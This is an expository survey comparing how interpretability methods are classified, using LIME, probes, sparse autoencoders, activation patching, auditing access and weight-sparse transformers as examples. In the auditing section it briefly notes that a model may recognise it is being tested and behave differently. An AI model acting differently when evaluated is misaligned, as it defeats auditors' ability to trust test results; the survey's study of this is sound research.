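Exemplar methods find real inputs that strongly activate a neuron or layer. Structured probes use relations between inputs, such as that between a statement and its negation, to look for a property, and can work without labels. Path patching is activation patching along chosen connections between components. The logit lens applies a language model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there. Causal abstraction matches parts of a network to the variables of a simpler algorithm and checks the match by swapping activations. Hypothesis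 testing here means checking a proposed explanation of a network by changing whatever the explanation implies is irrelevant. Intrinsic methods make a network easier to interpret during training.

Three of the eleven methods are local, four are global and four are both. For comprehensiveness, four are partial, four are comprehensive and three are both. The two headings give almost the same information, since nine of the eleven methods have matching labels: local and partial, global and comprehensive, or "both" under each heading. This isn't surprising, because Bereska and Gavves define each heading partly by whether a method deals with specific components or the whole model. The logit lens is the best argument for keeping the headings separate, because a researcher can apply it at every layer but learns only one kind of thing about each layer.

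With four of eleven methods marked "both", locality doesn't do much to separate methods. Bereska and Gavves explain that their labels record general tendencies and that some methods can be local or global depending on the application. This is reasonable, but their examples use "both" in different ways:

- Probing is both because simple linear probes may give local insight into individual features, while more sophisticated structured probes can find global patterns. This is a difference between two versions of a technique. But structured probes have their own row in the original table, and that row is also marked "both".
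- Sparse autoencoders are both because they break down individual activations but aim to separate features across the entire model. Here the local part is the material and the global part is the ambition. An autoencoder trained on one layer is still a study of one layer.
- Path patching is both because a researcher makes small changes and traces their effects across layers. The intervention is local and the conclusion is about something larger.

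By the third of these standards, activation patching could also be classed as "both". In the Louvre and Colosseum experiment, the researcher repeats a local swap for every layer, which produces a map of the whole network for one pair of prompts. Locality in this sense depends more on the experiment than on the method, so recording which parts of the network each study covered would be more informative than giving the method a single label.

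### Localising behaviour and decoding information

In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) divide methods by what the researcher wants to find out. Behaviour localisation aims to find which inputs or components are responsible for a specific prediction, and information decoding aims to find what information a network's activations contain. In a footnote, they say that other researchers commonly call behaviour localisation "local explanation".

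The footnote is about one prediction, so it keeps the XAI meaning of "local". But "localising" can also mean finding a place inside the network. Ferrando and colleagues therefore put input attribution, which scores parts of the input, next to component attribution, which scores parts of the network. LIME is an example of input attribution, and activation patching is an example of component attribution.

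The mathematics makes the pairing look natural. A simple way to score the $i$-th token of an input $x$ is to remove it and see how much the score of the predicted word $w$ falls:

$$f_w(x)-f_w(x_{-i})$$

Activation patching makes the same kind of comparison for a component $c$:

$$\mathrm{diff}\bigl(f(x),\;f(x\mid \mathrm{do}(f^c(x)=\tilde h))\bigr)$$

Here $f^c(x)$ is the component's normal activation, "do" means the researcher replaces it with the value $\tilde h$, and "diff" measures the change in the output, for example as a difference in probability. In both cases the researcher changes one thing and measures the effect on one prediction. Ferrando and colleagues note this connection, and also describe how researchers have extended gradient methods from scoring inputs to scoring components.

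Information decoding instead tests what information a model encodes. In their example, a model has to work out which noun a pronoun refers to in a language where grammatical gender helps, and a decoding method would test whether and how the model encodes the gender of nouns. Probing is a decoding method. By this definition, a sparse autoencoder would be one too, since it lists the active features without a researcher having to name them in advance.

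Decoding differs from both local and global explanation. Finding out that a layer encodes gender takes many inputs, whereas a local explanation covers one prediction. But the finding explains little about the model's behaviour as a whole, which is what a global explanation describes.

The footnote also doesn't cover everything under behaviour localisation, which includes the search for circuits. To find a circuit, a researcher has to design a set of prompts for a particular task, so the result covers a group of inputs, much like the "cohort" and "glocal" explanations in XAI. Another method under the same heading fits a linear function that predicts what happens when a researcher changes any subset of components. This method is global by Søgaard's definition because it fits parameters to data.

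Even so, these two headings are easier to apply than locality, because readers do not have to decide how much of a network counts as local. A reader who wants to know why a model gave one answer can start with localisation, and one who wants to know what a layer represents can start with decoding.

### The five methods under both meanings

The table below classifies the five example methods by how many inputs an explanation covers (the XAI meaning of "local" and "global") and by how much of the network it covers (Bereska and Gavves's meaning). Bereska and Gavves themselves classify probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching.

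| Method | Inputs covered | Network covered |
|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree | Global; one path is local | Outside the scheme, as there is no network |
| LIME | Local | Global by definition, though not in their table |
| Linear probe | Global | Both; local if trained on one layer |
| Sparse autoencoder | Global | Both |
| Activation patching | Local | Local |

LIME is local when the term refers to predictions, because it explains one prediction, but global when the term refers to components, because it treats the whole network as a single function from input to output. A linear probe is the reverse, because it is trained on many inputs but usually reads one layer. Sparse autoencoders are global in the first sense and "both" in the second. Activation patching is local in both senses because, in its basic form, it uses one pair of prompts and changes one activation.

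The probe and the autoencoder in the middle column only partly fit the label "global." In XAI, a global explanation has to cover all inputs and the whole model. These two requirements are equivalent for someone who can see only a black box's inputs and outputs. But a researcher with access to the model's internals can study one part of it over many inputs, which meets only the first requirement.

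If the bank's loan model is a neural network, a method can cover one input or many, and either the whole network or one layer. Running LIME on one applicant covers one input, and training a tree to imitate the model covers many, but both cover the whole network. A probe that tests whether the third layer encodes self-employment covers many inputs and one layer. A patching experiment that copies the third layer's activation from an approved applicant to a rejected one, to see if the decision changes, covers one pair of inputs and one layer. The patching experiment is local in both senses, while LIME is local only in the XAI sense and the probe only in Bereska and Gavves's.

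## Model-agnostic or model-specific: from range of use to access to the inside

XAI surveys classify LIME as model-agnostic, and probing and activation patching as model-specific. LIME only requires running the model, while the other two methods require access to its internals. The labels therefore combine which kinds of model a method works on with how much of the model its user needs to see. The XAI surveys focused mostly on range of use because their readers worked with many kinds of model. Access matters more in reviews of inner interpretability.

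### A definition in terms of inputs

Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, define the distinction using category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes processes by what goes in, what comes out and how they combine. They treat a model as a process $\hat\mu:\mathcal X\times\mathcal P\to\mathcal Y$, which takes an input from $\mathcal X$ and parameters from $\mathcal P$ and returns an output in $\mathcal Y$. An explainer is another process. It takes an input from a set $\mathcal X'$, uses parameters of its own (the weights of LIME's simple model, for example) and returns an explanation. The two kinds of explainer differ in what $\mathcal X'$ contains:

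$$\text{model-agnostic: }\mathcal X'=\mathcal Y\times\mathcal X,\qquad \text{model-specific: }\mathcal X'=\mathcal Y\times\mathcal X\times\mathcal P$$

A model-agnostic explainer therefore gets only the model's inputs and outputs, while a model-specific one also gets its parameters.

It follows that a model-agnostic explainer can't distinguish between two models that always give the same outputs. Suppose two small networks score a loan applicant's risk from the number of missed payments, $x_1$, and the number of open loans, $x_2$:

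$$f_A(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad f_B(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

Neither number can be negative, so both networks give every applicant the score $x_1+x_2$. LIME returns the same weights for both, apart from random variation in its altered copies. Inside, network A has one neuron that responds to the total, while network B has two neurons that each respond to one input. An engineer could stop network B from using the number of open loans by switching off one neuron, but this wouldn't work in network A.

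Barbiero and colleagues' formal definition gives post-hoc explainers the same inputs as model-specific ones, including the model's parameters. Read literally, this excludes LIME, which doesn't use the parameters, even though they list it as a well-known post-hoc method. The definition works better if post-hoc explainers may use the parameters but don't have to. They also count every intrinsic method as model-specific, but a decision tree used directly is both the model and the explanation, so there is no separate model whose parameters it could take as input.

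### Why users wanted model-agnostic methods

In 2016, people usually got explanations by using a model they could read, such as a decision tree or a short list of rules. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued for separating the explanation from the model because they thought readable models were too restrictive for many tasks. For example, a short set of rules can't cover the vocabulary needed to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, let alone combinations of words such as negations.

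Ribeiro and colleagues' other arguments are about convenience. If explanations don't depend on the model, a company can replace its model without teaching users to read a new kind of explanation, and can compare two candidate models using the same kind of explanation. It can also adjust the explanation to the user. They mention one case where users found 41 rules overwhelming and another where a user patiently went through 29,050.

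One example compares LIME's explanations of how two classifiers handled the sentence "This is not bad." One classifier was a logistic regression that counted single words, and the other was a neural network that used lists of numbers representing whole sentences. LIME explained both predictions as weights on words. For the neural network, it gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", because only the two words together made the prediction positive. The two explanations are easy to compare, but the neural network's could mislead a reader into thinking that it treats "bad" as a good sign by itself, because a list of separate weights cannot show that the words matter as a pair.

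Model-agnostic methods also suit people who aren't allowed to see the model. A bank that buys credit scores from another company may only be able to submit applications and read the scores. Bereska and Gavves accept that such methods are practical for proprietary models, but object that they give no insight into how a model reaches its decisions.

Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that an approximate explanation may not be enough where the law requires an exact one. They add that an explanation of a black box is harder to act on, whereas users can feed corrections directly into some readable models.

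### An older version from rule extraction

Researchers had faced the same choice when they tried to extract if-then rules from trained neural networks. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and dates the earliest method to 1988. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed an influential classification with five criteria. Three are the form of the rules, their quality and the amount of computation needed to extract them. The other two, translucency and portability, cover what XAI surveys later combined in the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods.

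Translucency is the degree to which a method uses the inside of the network. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) calls it the most important of the five criteria. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, describes three categories:

- Decompositional methods extract rules for each hidden and output unit, then combine them into rules for the whole network.
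- Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and look for rules that lead directly from inputs to outputs.
- Eclectic methods have elements of both.

For example, a decompositional method might be applied to a unit with three yes/no inputs, weighted 2, 2 and 1. The unit switches on when the total reaches 3. Any two inputs are enough, but one is not, so the method extracts the rule "on if at least two of the three are present". To find such rules, it may have to check every combination of inputs. There are 8 combinations for three inputs and more than a billion for thirty. Diederich notes that the search grows exponentially, so researchers use shortcuts to limit it.

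A pedagogical method, such as Trepan from Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), avoids this search. Diederich describes a similar procedure for support vector machines, which are classifiers but not neural networks. The trained classifier labels a set of inputs, and a rule learner is then trained on those labels. He and his collaborators tried this on a classifier that identified who wrote business news articles, and obtained seven rules with 17 conditions in total. Each condition tested how prominent a word such as "market" or "percent" was in the article. The rules were short, but Diederich considers rules of this kind hard to understand because their conditions are single words taken out of context.

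The procedure does not require the classifier to be a support vector machine. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) calls the pedagogical approach "inherently model-agnostic" and cites LIME as a recent example.

Portability is the degree to which a method works across network architectures and ways of training. A decompositional method that works on any trained network of a common type is more portable than one that needs a special training procedure, even though both examine the network's internals. El Mekkaoui and colleagues have trouble matching translucency and portability to modern terms. In one passage they compare translucency to the model-agnostic/model-specific distinction and portability to the intrinsic/post-hoc one, but in another they describe portability as a special case of model-agnostic versus model-specific. Both comparisons are understandable, since "model-agnostic"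 now implies both that a method doesn't examine the model's internals and that it works on any model.

### When a review covers only the inside

Räuker and colleagues leave black-box techniques and input attribution out of their survey. They say these are no less valuable for building safer AI, but that inner methods are attracting much interest and better suit goals such as modifying a network by hand.

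Once a survey leaves these methods out, nearly everything in it is model-specific. Much of mechanistic interpretability is model-specific in the terms of the XAI surveys. This label is accurate but not very informative, because it covers probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching as well as methods for inspecting an ensemble of decision trees. Räuker and colleagues instead sort methods by the part of the network they explain.

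The scope of their survey also doesn't match the division between model-agnostic and model-specific methods. Integrated gradients is model-specific because it needs the network's gradients, but the survey excludes it because it scores inputs. The survey does include work that uses gradients to score neurons.

Shapley values are another example. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players, and SHAP is based on them. For a set $N$ of $n$ items, the share of item $i$ is

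$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the items in $S$ are present. This is an average of how much the output changes when $i$ joins the items already there. If the items are inputs, a user can estimate the shares by running the model on altered inputs. If they are neurons, a researcher has to switch neurons off inside the network. The same formula is therefore model-agnostic for inputs and model-specific for neurons, and only the neuron version falls within the survey by Räuker and colleagues.

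### Four families, from the outside in

Bereska and Gavves cover methods from both sides of the old distinction, but they sort them into four families:

- Behavioural methods use only inputs and outputs. One example is comparing minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ in a single respect, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical version of it. LIME and Shapley-based methods also belong here.
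- Attributional methods use gradients to trace an output back to parts of the input. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are examples.
- Concept-based methods look for high-level concepts in a network's internal representations. Probes belong here, as does representation engineering, in which researchers change the representations to strengthen a concept such as honesty.
- Mechanistic methods build up an account of the network's computations from small parts, such as neurons, features and connections.

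Bereska and Gavves order methods "from the outside in", as behavioural, attributional, concept-based and mechanistic, and these categories differ in more than access. Attributional methods require more access than behavioural ones because the user needs gradients. Moving from attributional to concept-based methods changes what the researcher wants to explain, from parts of the input to internal representations. Concept-based and mechanistic methods can need the same access, and differ mainly in whether the researcher starts from a concept or from the network's parts, and in how much the researcher aims to show about causes.

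Barez and colleagues use almost the same four families. The strengths and limits in the table below are the ones they give. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. A concept bottleneck model is a network trained to base its output on concepts that people chose in advance.

| Family | Examples in Bereska and Gavves | Examples in Barez and colleagues | Strengths | Limits |
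|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Minimal pairs, LIME | Benchmarks, red-teaming | Fast; practical for covering many safety risks | Not designed to reveal internal computation |
| Input attribution | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | LIME, SHAP, saliency maps | Scales well; gives explanations for individual tokens | Shows which inputs matter, not how the model uses them |
| Concept-based | Probes, representation engineering | Probes, concept bottleneck models | Reveals encoded information; allows targeted changes | Not mechanistic unless researchers also test causes |
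| Mechanistic | Circuits, analysis of features | Circuits, sparse autoencoders | Reveals algorithms; allows targeted changes | Needs a lot of computation |

The main difference between the two schemes is where they put LIME. Bereska and Gavves call it behavioural because they classify it by the access it needs. Barez and colleagues group it with saliency maps, based on the question it is used to answer, namely which inputs matter. Their behavioural family consists mostly of tests of what a model does.

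Barez and colleagues group LIME and integrated gradients under input attribution. This makes sense for someone comparing explanations, since both methods score parts of an input. But the category then includes both model-agnostic and model-specific methods, so someone who can only query a model would still have to check which of them will work.

Barez and colleagues also mention research showing that some attribution methods are insensitive to the model's parameters. Such a method may be model-specific by Barbiero and colleagues' definition, because it takes the parameters as input, and still produce much the same explanation when they change. Access to a model's parameters therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation reflects what happens inside the model.

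The two reviews also differ on how the families relate. Bereska and Gavves compare the move towards inner interpretability to psychology's move from behaviourism, which studied only observable behaviour, to cognitive neuroscience. This comparison suggests that studying the inside of models will largely replace black-box methods. Barez and colleagues expect researchers to keep using both, partly because mechanistic work takes much more time and computing power.

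They do think that some tasks need mechanistic methods, such as verifying that a model lacks a capability, since behavioural tests can only confirm that it has one. But they also say that mechanistic analysis may find one way a network produces a behaviour and miss others. An analysis that can miss a mechanism can't establish that a capability is absent either, though it could add to the evidence.

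### Access as a question for auditors

An outside auditor usually examines one particular model, so whether the company will allow the access a method needs matters more than whether the method works on other models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only query the system and see its outputs. White-box access adds access to the system's inner workings, such as weights, activations and gradients. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company developed and deployed the system, such as code, data, documentation and internal test results.

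Casper and colleagues found that audits of leading systems had mostly relied on black-box access. They argue that white-box access lets auditors mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it (train it further), while outside-the-box access helps them design better-targeted tests. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because a verdict means less if the auditor could only query the model.

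The distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods has no equivalent of outside-the-box access. In Barbiero and colleagues' definition, an explainer can take inputs, outputs and parameters, but not training data or a company's internal reports, which could matter a great deal to an auditor who wants to know why a loan model penalises people who have recently moved.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum requirement for an audit. It counts being model-agnostic as an advantage, since the same audit works regardless of a system's internals, and warns that broader access could expose trade secrets or help attackers. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, because the minimum access for an audit may not be enough for a rigorous one.

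The paper's claim that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice is too strong because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The results are accurate for the queries the auditor ran, but deployment may differ in ways the model can detect.

The two papers also define white-box access differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes the training procedure and source code in it, while Casper and colleagues count code and information about development methods as outside-the-box access. A law or contract that promised auditors "white-box access" would therefore have to list what the term covers.

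Black-box systems differ in how much of their output they reveal. LIME normally uses the probability a classifier gives to each class, but some systems return only an answer. An auditor could then fit LIME's simple model to yes/no answers or, if the system's answers to the same input vary, estimate the probabilities by repeating the query. Both options give less precise information than the actual probabilities.

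### Range of use and access as separate questions

Søgaard objects that if "model-specific" is defined by range of use, the methods it covers change as new kinds of model appear. He asks how to classify a method that works on all known models but not on all possible ones. For example, reading a network's attention weights was useful for only some language models before transformers became standard, and now works on most of them.

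Defining the distinction by access avoids this problem, since reading attention weights requires access to the inside of the model however common attention becomes. But a user can't tell from access alone which models a method works on. Linear probes and the logit lens both need access to the inside, but a linear probe can work on the activations of almost any neural network, while the logit lens needs a model whose final output step also makes sense when applied to earlier layers. A set of written questions for testing a language model requires no access to its inside, but can't be used on a loan model that takes a row of numbers. The 1995 scheme handled such cases better by treating translucency and portability as separate criteria.

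The table below classifies the five example methods by access and range of use, and by family in the two reviews.

| Method | Access needed | Works on | Bereska and Gavves | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree, used directly | The tree itself | Only itself | Outside the families | Outside the families |
| LIME | Outputs, preferably with probabilities | Any classifier whose inputs a user can split into parts | Behavioural | Input attribution |
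| Linear probe | Reading activations | Almost any neural network | Concept-based | Concept-based |
| Sparse autoencoder | Reading a very large number of activations | Almost any neural network | Mechanistic | Mechanistic |
| Activation patching | Reading and changing activations | Almost any neural network | Mechanistic | Mechanistic |

A decision tree that imitates a black box differs from one used directly because a person can build it for any classifier using only that classifier's outputs.

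A method that works on many models can still produce findings that apply to only one. If the bank replaces its neural network, it can train a new probe for self-employment, but it can't reuse the direction that the old probe found. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that two networks use the same direction for the same property. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that an intervention that steers one model may fail on another. Reviews of inner interpretability use the term "universality" when they discuss whether different networks nevertheless learn similar features and circuits.

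## Ante-hoc or post-hoc: from choosing a simple model to training a readable network

A bank that has to explain its loan decisions can take the ante-hoc route and use a model people can understand from the start, such as a small decision tree. Or it can take the post-hoc route, training whichever network predicts best and then using LIME to explain that network's decisions.

An approach in between is to build a network that produces an explanation along with its prediction. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): From Inherent Explainability to Large Language Models*, use "ante-hoc" only for models of this kind. They call decision trees and linear models inherently interpretable, because nobody has to add anything to make them so. They note that some other authors group both kinds together. In their view, post-hoc methods don't interfere with the model but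 may not give the true reasons for a prediction, while ante-hoc methods stay closer to those reasons but impose constraints that can reduce accuracy.

### Does an understandable model have to be less accurate?

Mumuni and Mumuni's survey includes a graph of accuracy against interpretability. Rule sets, decision trees and linear models are at the understandable but inaccurate end, and deep networks are at the other. If the graph is right, choosing an understandable model means losing accuracy, and post-hoc methods are a way to avoid that loss. According to the caption, the graph applies to complex problems, and simple models are competitive on simpler ones.

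In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) called the trade-off a myth and criticised a graph of this kind from DARPA, the US defence research agency. She argued that people should design interpretable models for areas such as criminal justice and healthcare instead of explaining black boxes afterwards.

One of her reasons, quoted in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024), is that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". A simple model that agreed with the black box on every input could replace it, so an explanation that can't replace the black box must be wrong on some inputs. This is a good argument against relying on models that imitate the black box, such as LIME's linear models or a tree that copies a network. It has less force against a linear probe, which only tests whether one layer encodes one property.

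*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, adds that explaining a black box with a second model is a practical problem because either model can fail. If LIME's output indicates to the bank that an applicant's recent move counted against him, the loan model may be penalising people who move, or LIME may have fitted its simple model badly. The survey also warns that a plausible explanation can discourage people from looking for an interpretable model that is just as accurate.

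The emphasis on high stakes comes from the history of the field. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin also co-wrote, says that researchers developed machine learning mainly for low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and placing online advertisements, where a few errors do little harm. It contrasts these tasks with Google's decision during the 2018 California wildfires to replace the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. But the article's definition of "black box" covers models that are secret as well as models that are too complicated. Publishing a secret model would let people understand it if it were simple, but not if it were a network with millions of parameters.

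Rudin's claim about accuracy is narrower than the title of her paper suggests. As *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* reports it, she finds little difference in performance between interpretable and black-box models, particularly when the data are structured and the input variables are meaningful in themselves (income or debt, for example, rather than single pixels). Finding a good interpretable model can also take time, effort and expert knowledge.

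*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) treats interpretability as a constraint on learning and shows that each possible relation between interpretability and accuracy can arise. A standard way of splitting up a model's error helps to explain this. If $\mathcal I$ is the set of interpretable models, $R(h)$ is the error of model $h$ on new cases, and $\hat h$ is the model that a learning procedure picks from $\mathcal I$ using limited data, then

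$$R(\hat h)=\min_{h\in\mathcal I}R(h)+\Bigl(R(\hat h)-\min_{h\in\mathcal I}R(h)\Bigr)$$

The first term is the error of the best interpretable model, which can't be lower than the error of the best model of any kind. The term in brackets is the extra error from having too little data to find the best interpretable model, and it often shrinks when there are fewer models to choose from. Restricting the choice to interpretable models can therefore raise the total error, lower it or leave it the same. The paper also shows that this constraint can make learning require more computation, which fits Rudin's point about effort.

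*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a black box with an interpretable generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input variable so that a user can look at each variable's effect on its own. The additive model's AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was slightly lower, at 0.900 compared with 0.917 for the black box.

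The paper then builds a predictor from the black box's explanations and finds that it performs nearly as well as the black box. It concludes that an accurate black box with explanations is a good combination, but concedes that an unfaithful explanation could score well for the wrong reasons. A mistake during the work also supports Rudin's side. The researchers read the wrong entry in LIME's output, which was the obvious one to read, and this reversed every explanation. They caught the mistake and wrote a test for it using a black box whose behaviour they already knew, but a bank's staff would usually have no such model to check against.

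Some replies to Rudin don't depend on accuracy. Sokol and Flach, in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), point out that post-hoc methods are the only option for an old system that nobody can rebuild or whose internals are inaccessible. They also cite a study of two public policy problems in which interpretable models were not necessarily more explainable than black boxes, though its researchers still stressed the importance of ante-hoc methods where mistakes are critical.

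The dispute has continued into 2026. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the trade-off contentious and reports the view that people seldom observe it in practice, largely because they have no objective measure of interpretability.

For data like the bank's, Rudin's advice seems sound, since the bank can fit both kinds of model and see how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using the understandable one. The advice is much harder to follow for language models, because no one has built a simple model, such as a decision tree, that can write code. An ante-hoc method for a language model therefore has to change the network's training.

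### What "post-hoc" comes after

Søgaard objects to the term "post-hoc" because it means different things for local and global methods. For a local method such as LIME, it means after the model has made a prediction. For a global method such as a linear probe, it means after the model has been trained, because the researcher fits the probe in a second round of training. A survey that divides methods into local and global as well as ante-hoc and post-hoc therefore uses "post-hoc" in one sense for its local methods and another for its global ones.

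Søgaard also doubts that the line between the two sides is sharp. In a footnote, he asks how to classify a probe trained together with the model during the model's last epoch, its final pass through the training data. Such a probe comes neither before nor after training.

The answer depends on a detail he leaves open. Suppose the bank trains its loan network for ten epochs and starts training a probe for self-employment in the tenth. In one version, the probe reads the network's activations, but the bank uses the probe's errors to update only the probe. The network ends up the same as it would have without the probe, so the method is post-hoc except in its timing. The probe may be slightly worse than one trained later, since the activations are still changing while it learns.

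In the other version, the bank trains both together to minimise

$$L_{\text{loan}}+\lambda L_{\text{probe}}$$

where the first term penalises wrong loan predictions, the second penalises the probe's mistakes, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. Now the probe's mistakes also change the network, which learns to make self-employment easy to read. This is an ante-hoc method. It also changes what the result means, since high accuracy could show only that the bank put the property there.

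Whether a method affects the model is therefore a better test than when someone uses it. This test also removes the double meaning, because LIME and an ordinary probe both leave the model unchanged. TracIn, another of Søgaard's examples, uses copies of a model saved during training to estimate how individual training examples influenced it. TracIn only reads these copies, so it is post-hoc under this test.

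Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers fine-tuned an already trained language model so that each attention head drew on only a few tokens. This is post-hoc in timing because it starts after the original training, but it produces a new, more readable model, and Barez and colleagues list it among the methods for making models interpretable by design.

### A lower rank in the later reviews

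Räuker and colleagues sort methods first by the part of the network they explain, and then by whether they are intrinsic (used during training) or post-hoc (used after it). They argue that how a technique operates on a network usually matters more to an engineer than when it is used. Their headings label seven families of methods as intrinsic, ten as post-hoc and one as both.

Some of the seven were developed for purposes other than explanation. Adversarial training, for example, trains a network on inputs designed to fool it, to make it more robust. Researchers later found that networks trained this way were also easier to interpret in several respects. Another family, self-explaining models, fits poorly for a different reason. Räuker and colleagues include prompting a large language model to explain its answer, which a user can do with a finished model without changing its training.

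Bereska and Gavves list eleven kinds of method in a table and label ten of them "post-hoc" in the column for phase. They label the other, "Intrinsic Methods", "Pre/During", so the column adds almost nothing to the row names. The "Intrinsic Methods" row covers techniques as different as new activation functions and penalties on the distance between connected neurons.

Elsewhere in the same review, Bereska and Gavves give the distinction a higher rank. Their main headings for current research are three phases: intrinsic work before training, developmental work during it and post-hoc work after it. They describe intrinsic methods inconsistently, in one place as improving interpretability during training and in another as coming before it.

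The table below classifies the five example methods by timing and by whether they affect the model.

| Method | Usual timing | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree, used directly | Before training, when someone chooses the type of model | The tree is the model |
| LIME | After a prediction | None |
| Linear probe | After training | None, unless its errors also train the network |
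| Sparse autoencoder | After training | None |
| Activation patching | After training, while the model runs | Changes activations for one run, but no parameters |

A tree that imitates a black box is post-hoc by either test.

### From simple models to constrained networks

While post-hoc methods came to fill most of the tables, the methods classed as ante-hoc changed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes early research on models that are interpretable by design, such as decision trees, linear models and generalized additive models. These models were small or medium-sized, and people could read them directly.

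Their own section on intrinsic interpretability instead covers how to build networks that are easier to analyse. One approach is to make activations sparse, so that few neurons are active at once. Another is to make weights sparse, so that each neuron has few connections. A third is to divide the network into modules that researchers can study separately. In one version of this, researchers assign each neuron a position in space and encourage connections between neighbours.

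Sharkey and colleagues say that even when a network is easy to decompose, researchers still have to find out what each part does and test their interpretation. Decision trees don't require this extra work. "Intrinsic" used to mean that a model was its own explanation, but for networks trained to be readable it means that the model is a better starting point for an explanation. Barez and colleagues likewise call interpretability a spectrum and say that current design methods don't make a network's computation immediately understandable.

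Networks can also get around the constraints. Barez and colleagues describe an activation function called SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by its share in a softmax, a formula that turns a list of numbers into positive shares adding up to one:

$$\text{SoLU}(u)_i=u_i\cdot\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

If two neurons have inputs of 4 and 1, their outputs are about 3.81 and 0.05, so the ratio between them grows from 4 to about 80. This competition encourages neurons to specialise, and more of them come to respond to a single concept. But the weak neurons still carry many properties at once, and a later step that rescales the activations can make their small signals large again.

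Concept bottleneck models are a different kind of ante-hoc network. The network has to score an input on each concept on the designers' list before making a prediction from the scores:

$$x\;\longrightarrow\;(c_1,\dots,c_k)\;\longrightarrow\;y$$

The bank could require its network to score applicants on "stable income" and "reliable repayment" and decide from those scores alone. A loan officer who knows a score is wrong could correct it and see whether the decision changes.

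Barez and colleagues distinguish these models, which constrain meaning, from interpretable-by-design models, which constrain structure, for example through sparsity or modularity. A concept bottleneck gives explanations in terms people already understand, but accuracy falls if the list of concepts leaves out something relevant. Structural constraints also reduce accuracy, though a larger model can recover some of it. They leave the network free to form its own concepts, which researchers then have to discover. Barez and colleagues therefore think structural constraints may be more useful for safety, since an important failure may be one that nobody thought to list.

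The contrast is less sharp than it first appears. Barez and colleagues state in their comparison that a concept bottleneck cannot discover features, but they also describe newer methods that derive concepts from a model's activations. Other variants restore accuracy by letting extra information pass through the bottleneck alongside the concepts, but this allows uninterpretable information to leak through. If the bank's network could pass along the applicant's postcode in this way, the scores for income and repayment would no longer account for its decisions.

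### A language model with one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested a structural constraint on small language models. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually keeping fewer weights. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

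The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, it must close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, depending on which one opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. They removed a neuron or other small unit by freezing its activation at its average value. They measured interpretability by the number of connections in the resulting circuits.

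Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model (an ordinary one, with few zero weights) that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the place where the string has to end. The model still performed the tasks as well when everything outside the circuits was frozen, but its performance dropped severely when only the circuits were removed.

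The best evidence that Gao and colleagues understood a circuit is that they correctly predicted when the model would fail. Their sparse model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the full model did make mistakes on long lists. Dense models of similar ability did too, which suggests that the method is not unique to sparse networks.

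They interpreted only three circuits by hand, though, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. They also acknowledge that a circuit's size doesn't fully capture whether people can understand it. Räuker and colleagues had cited an earlier study in which removing weights made individual neurons no more interpretable. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), is more encouraging. It found explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones.

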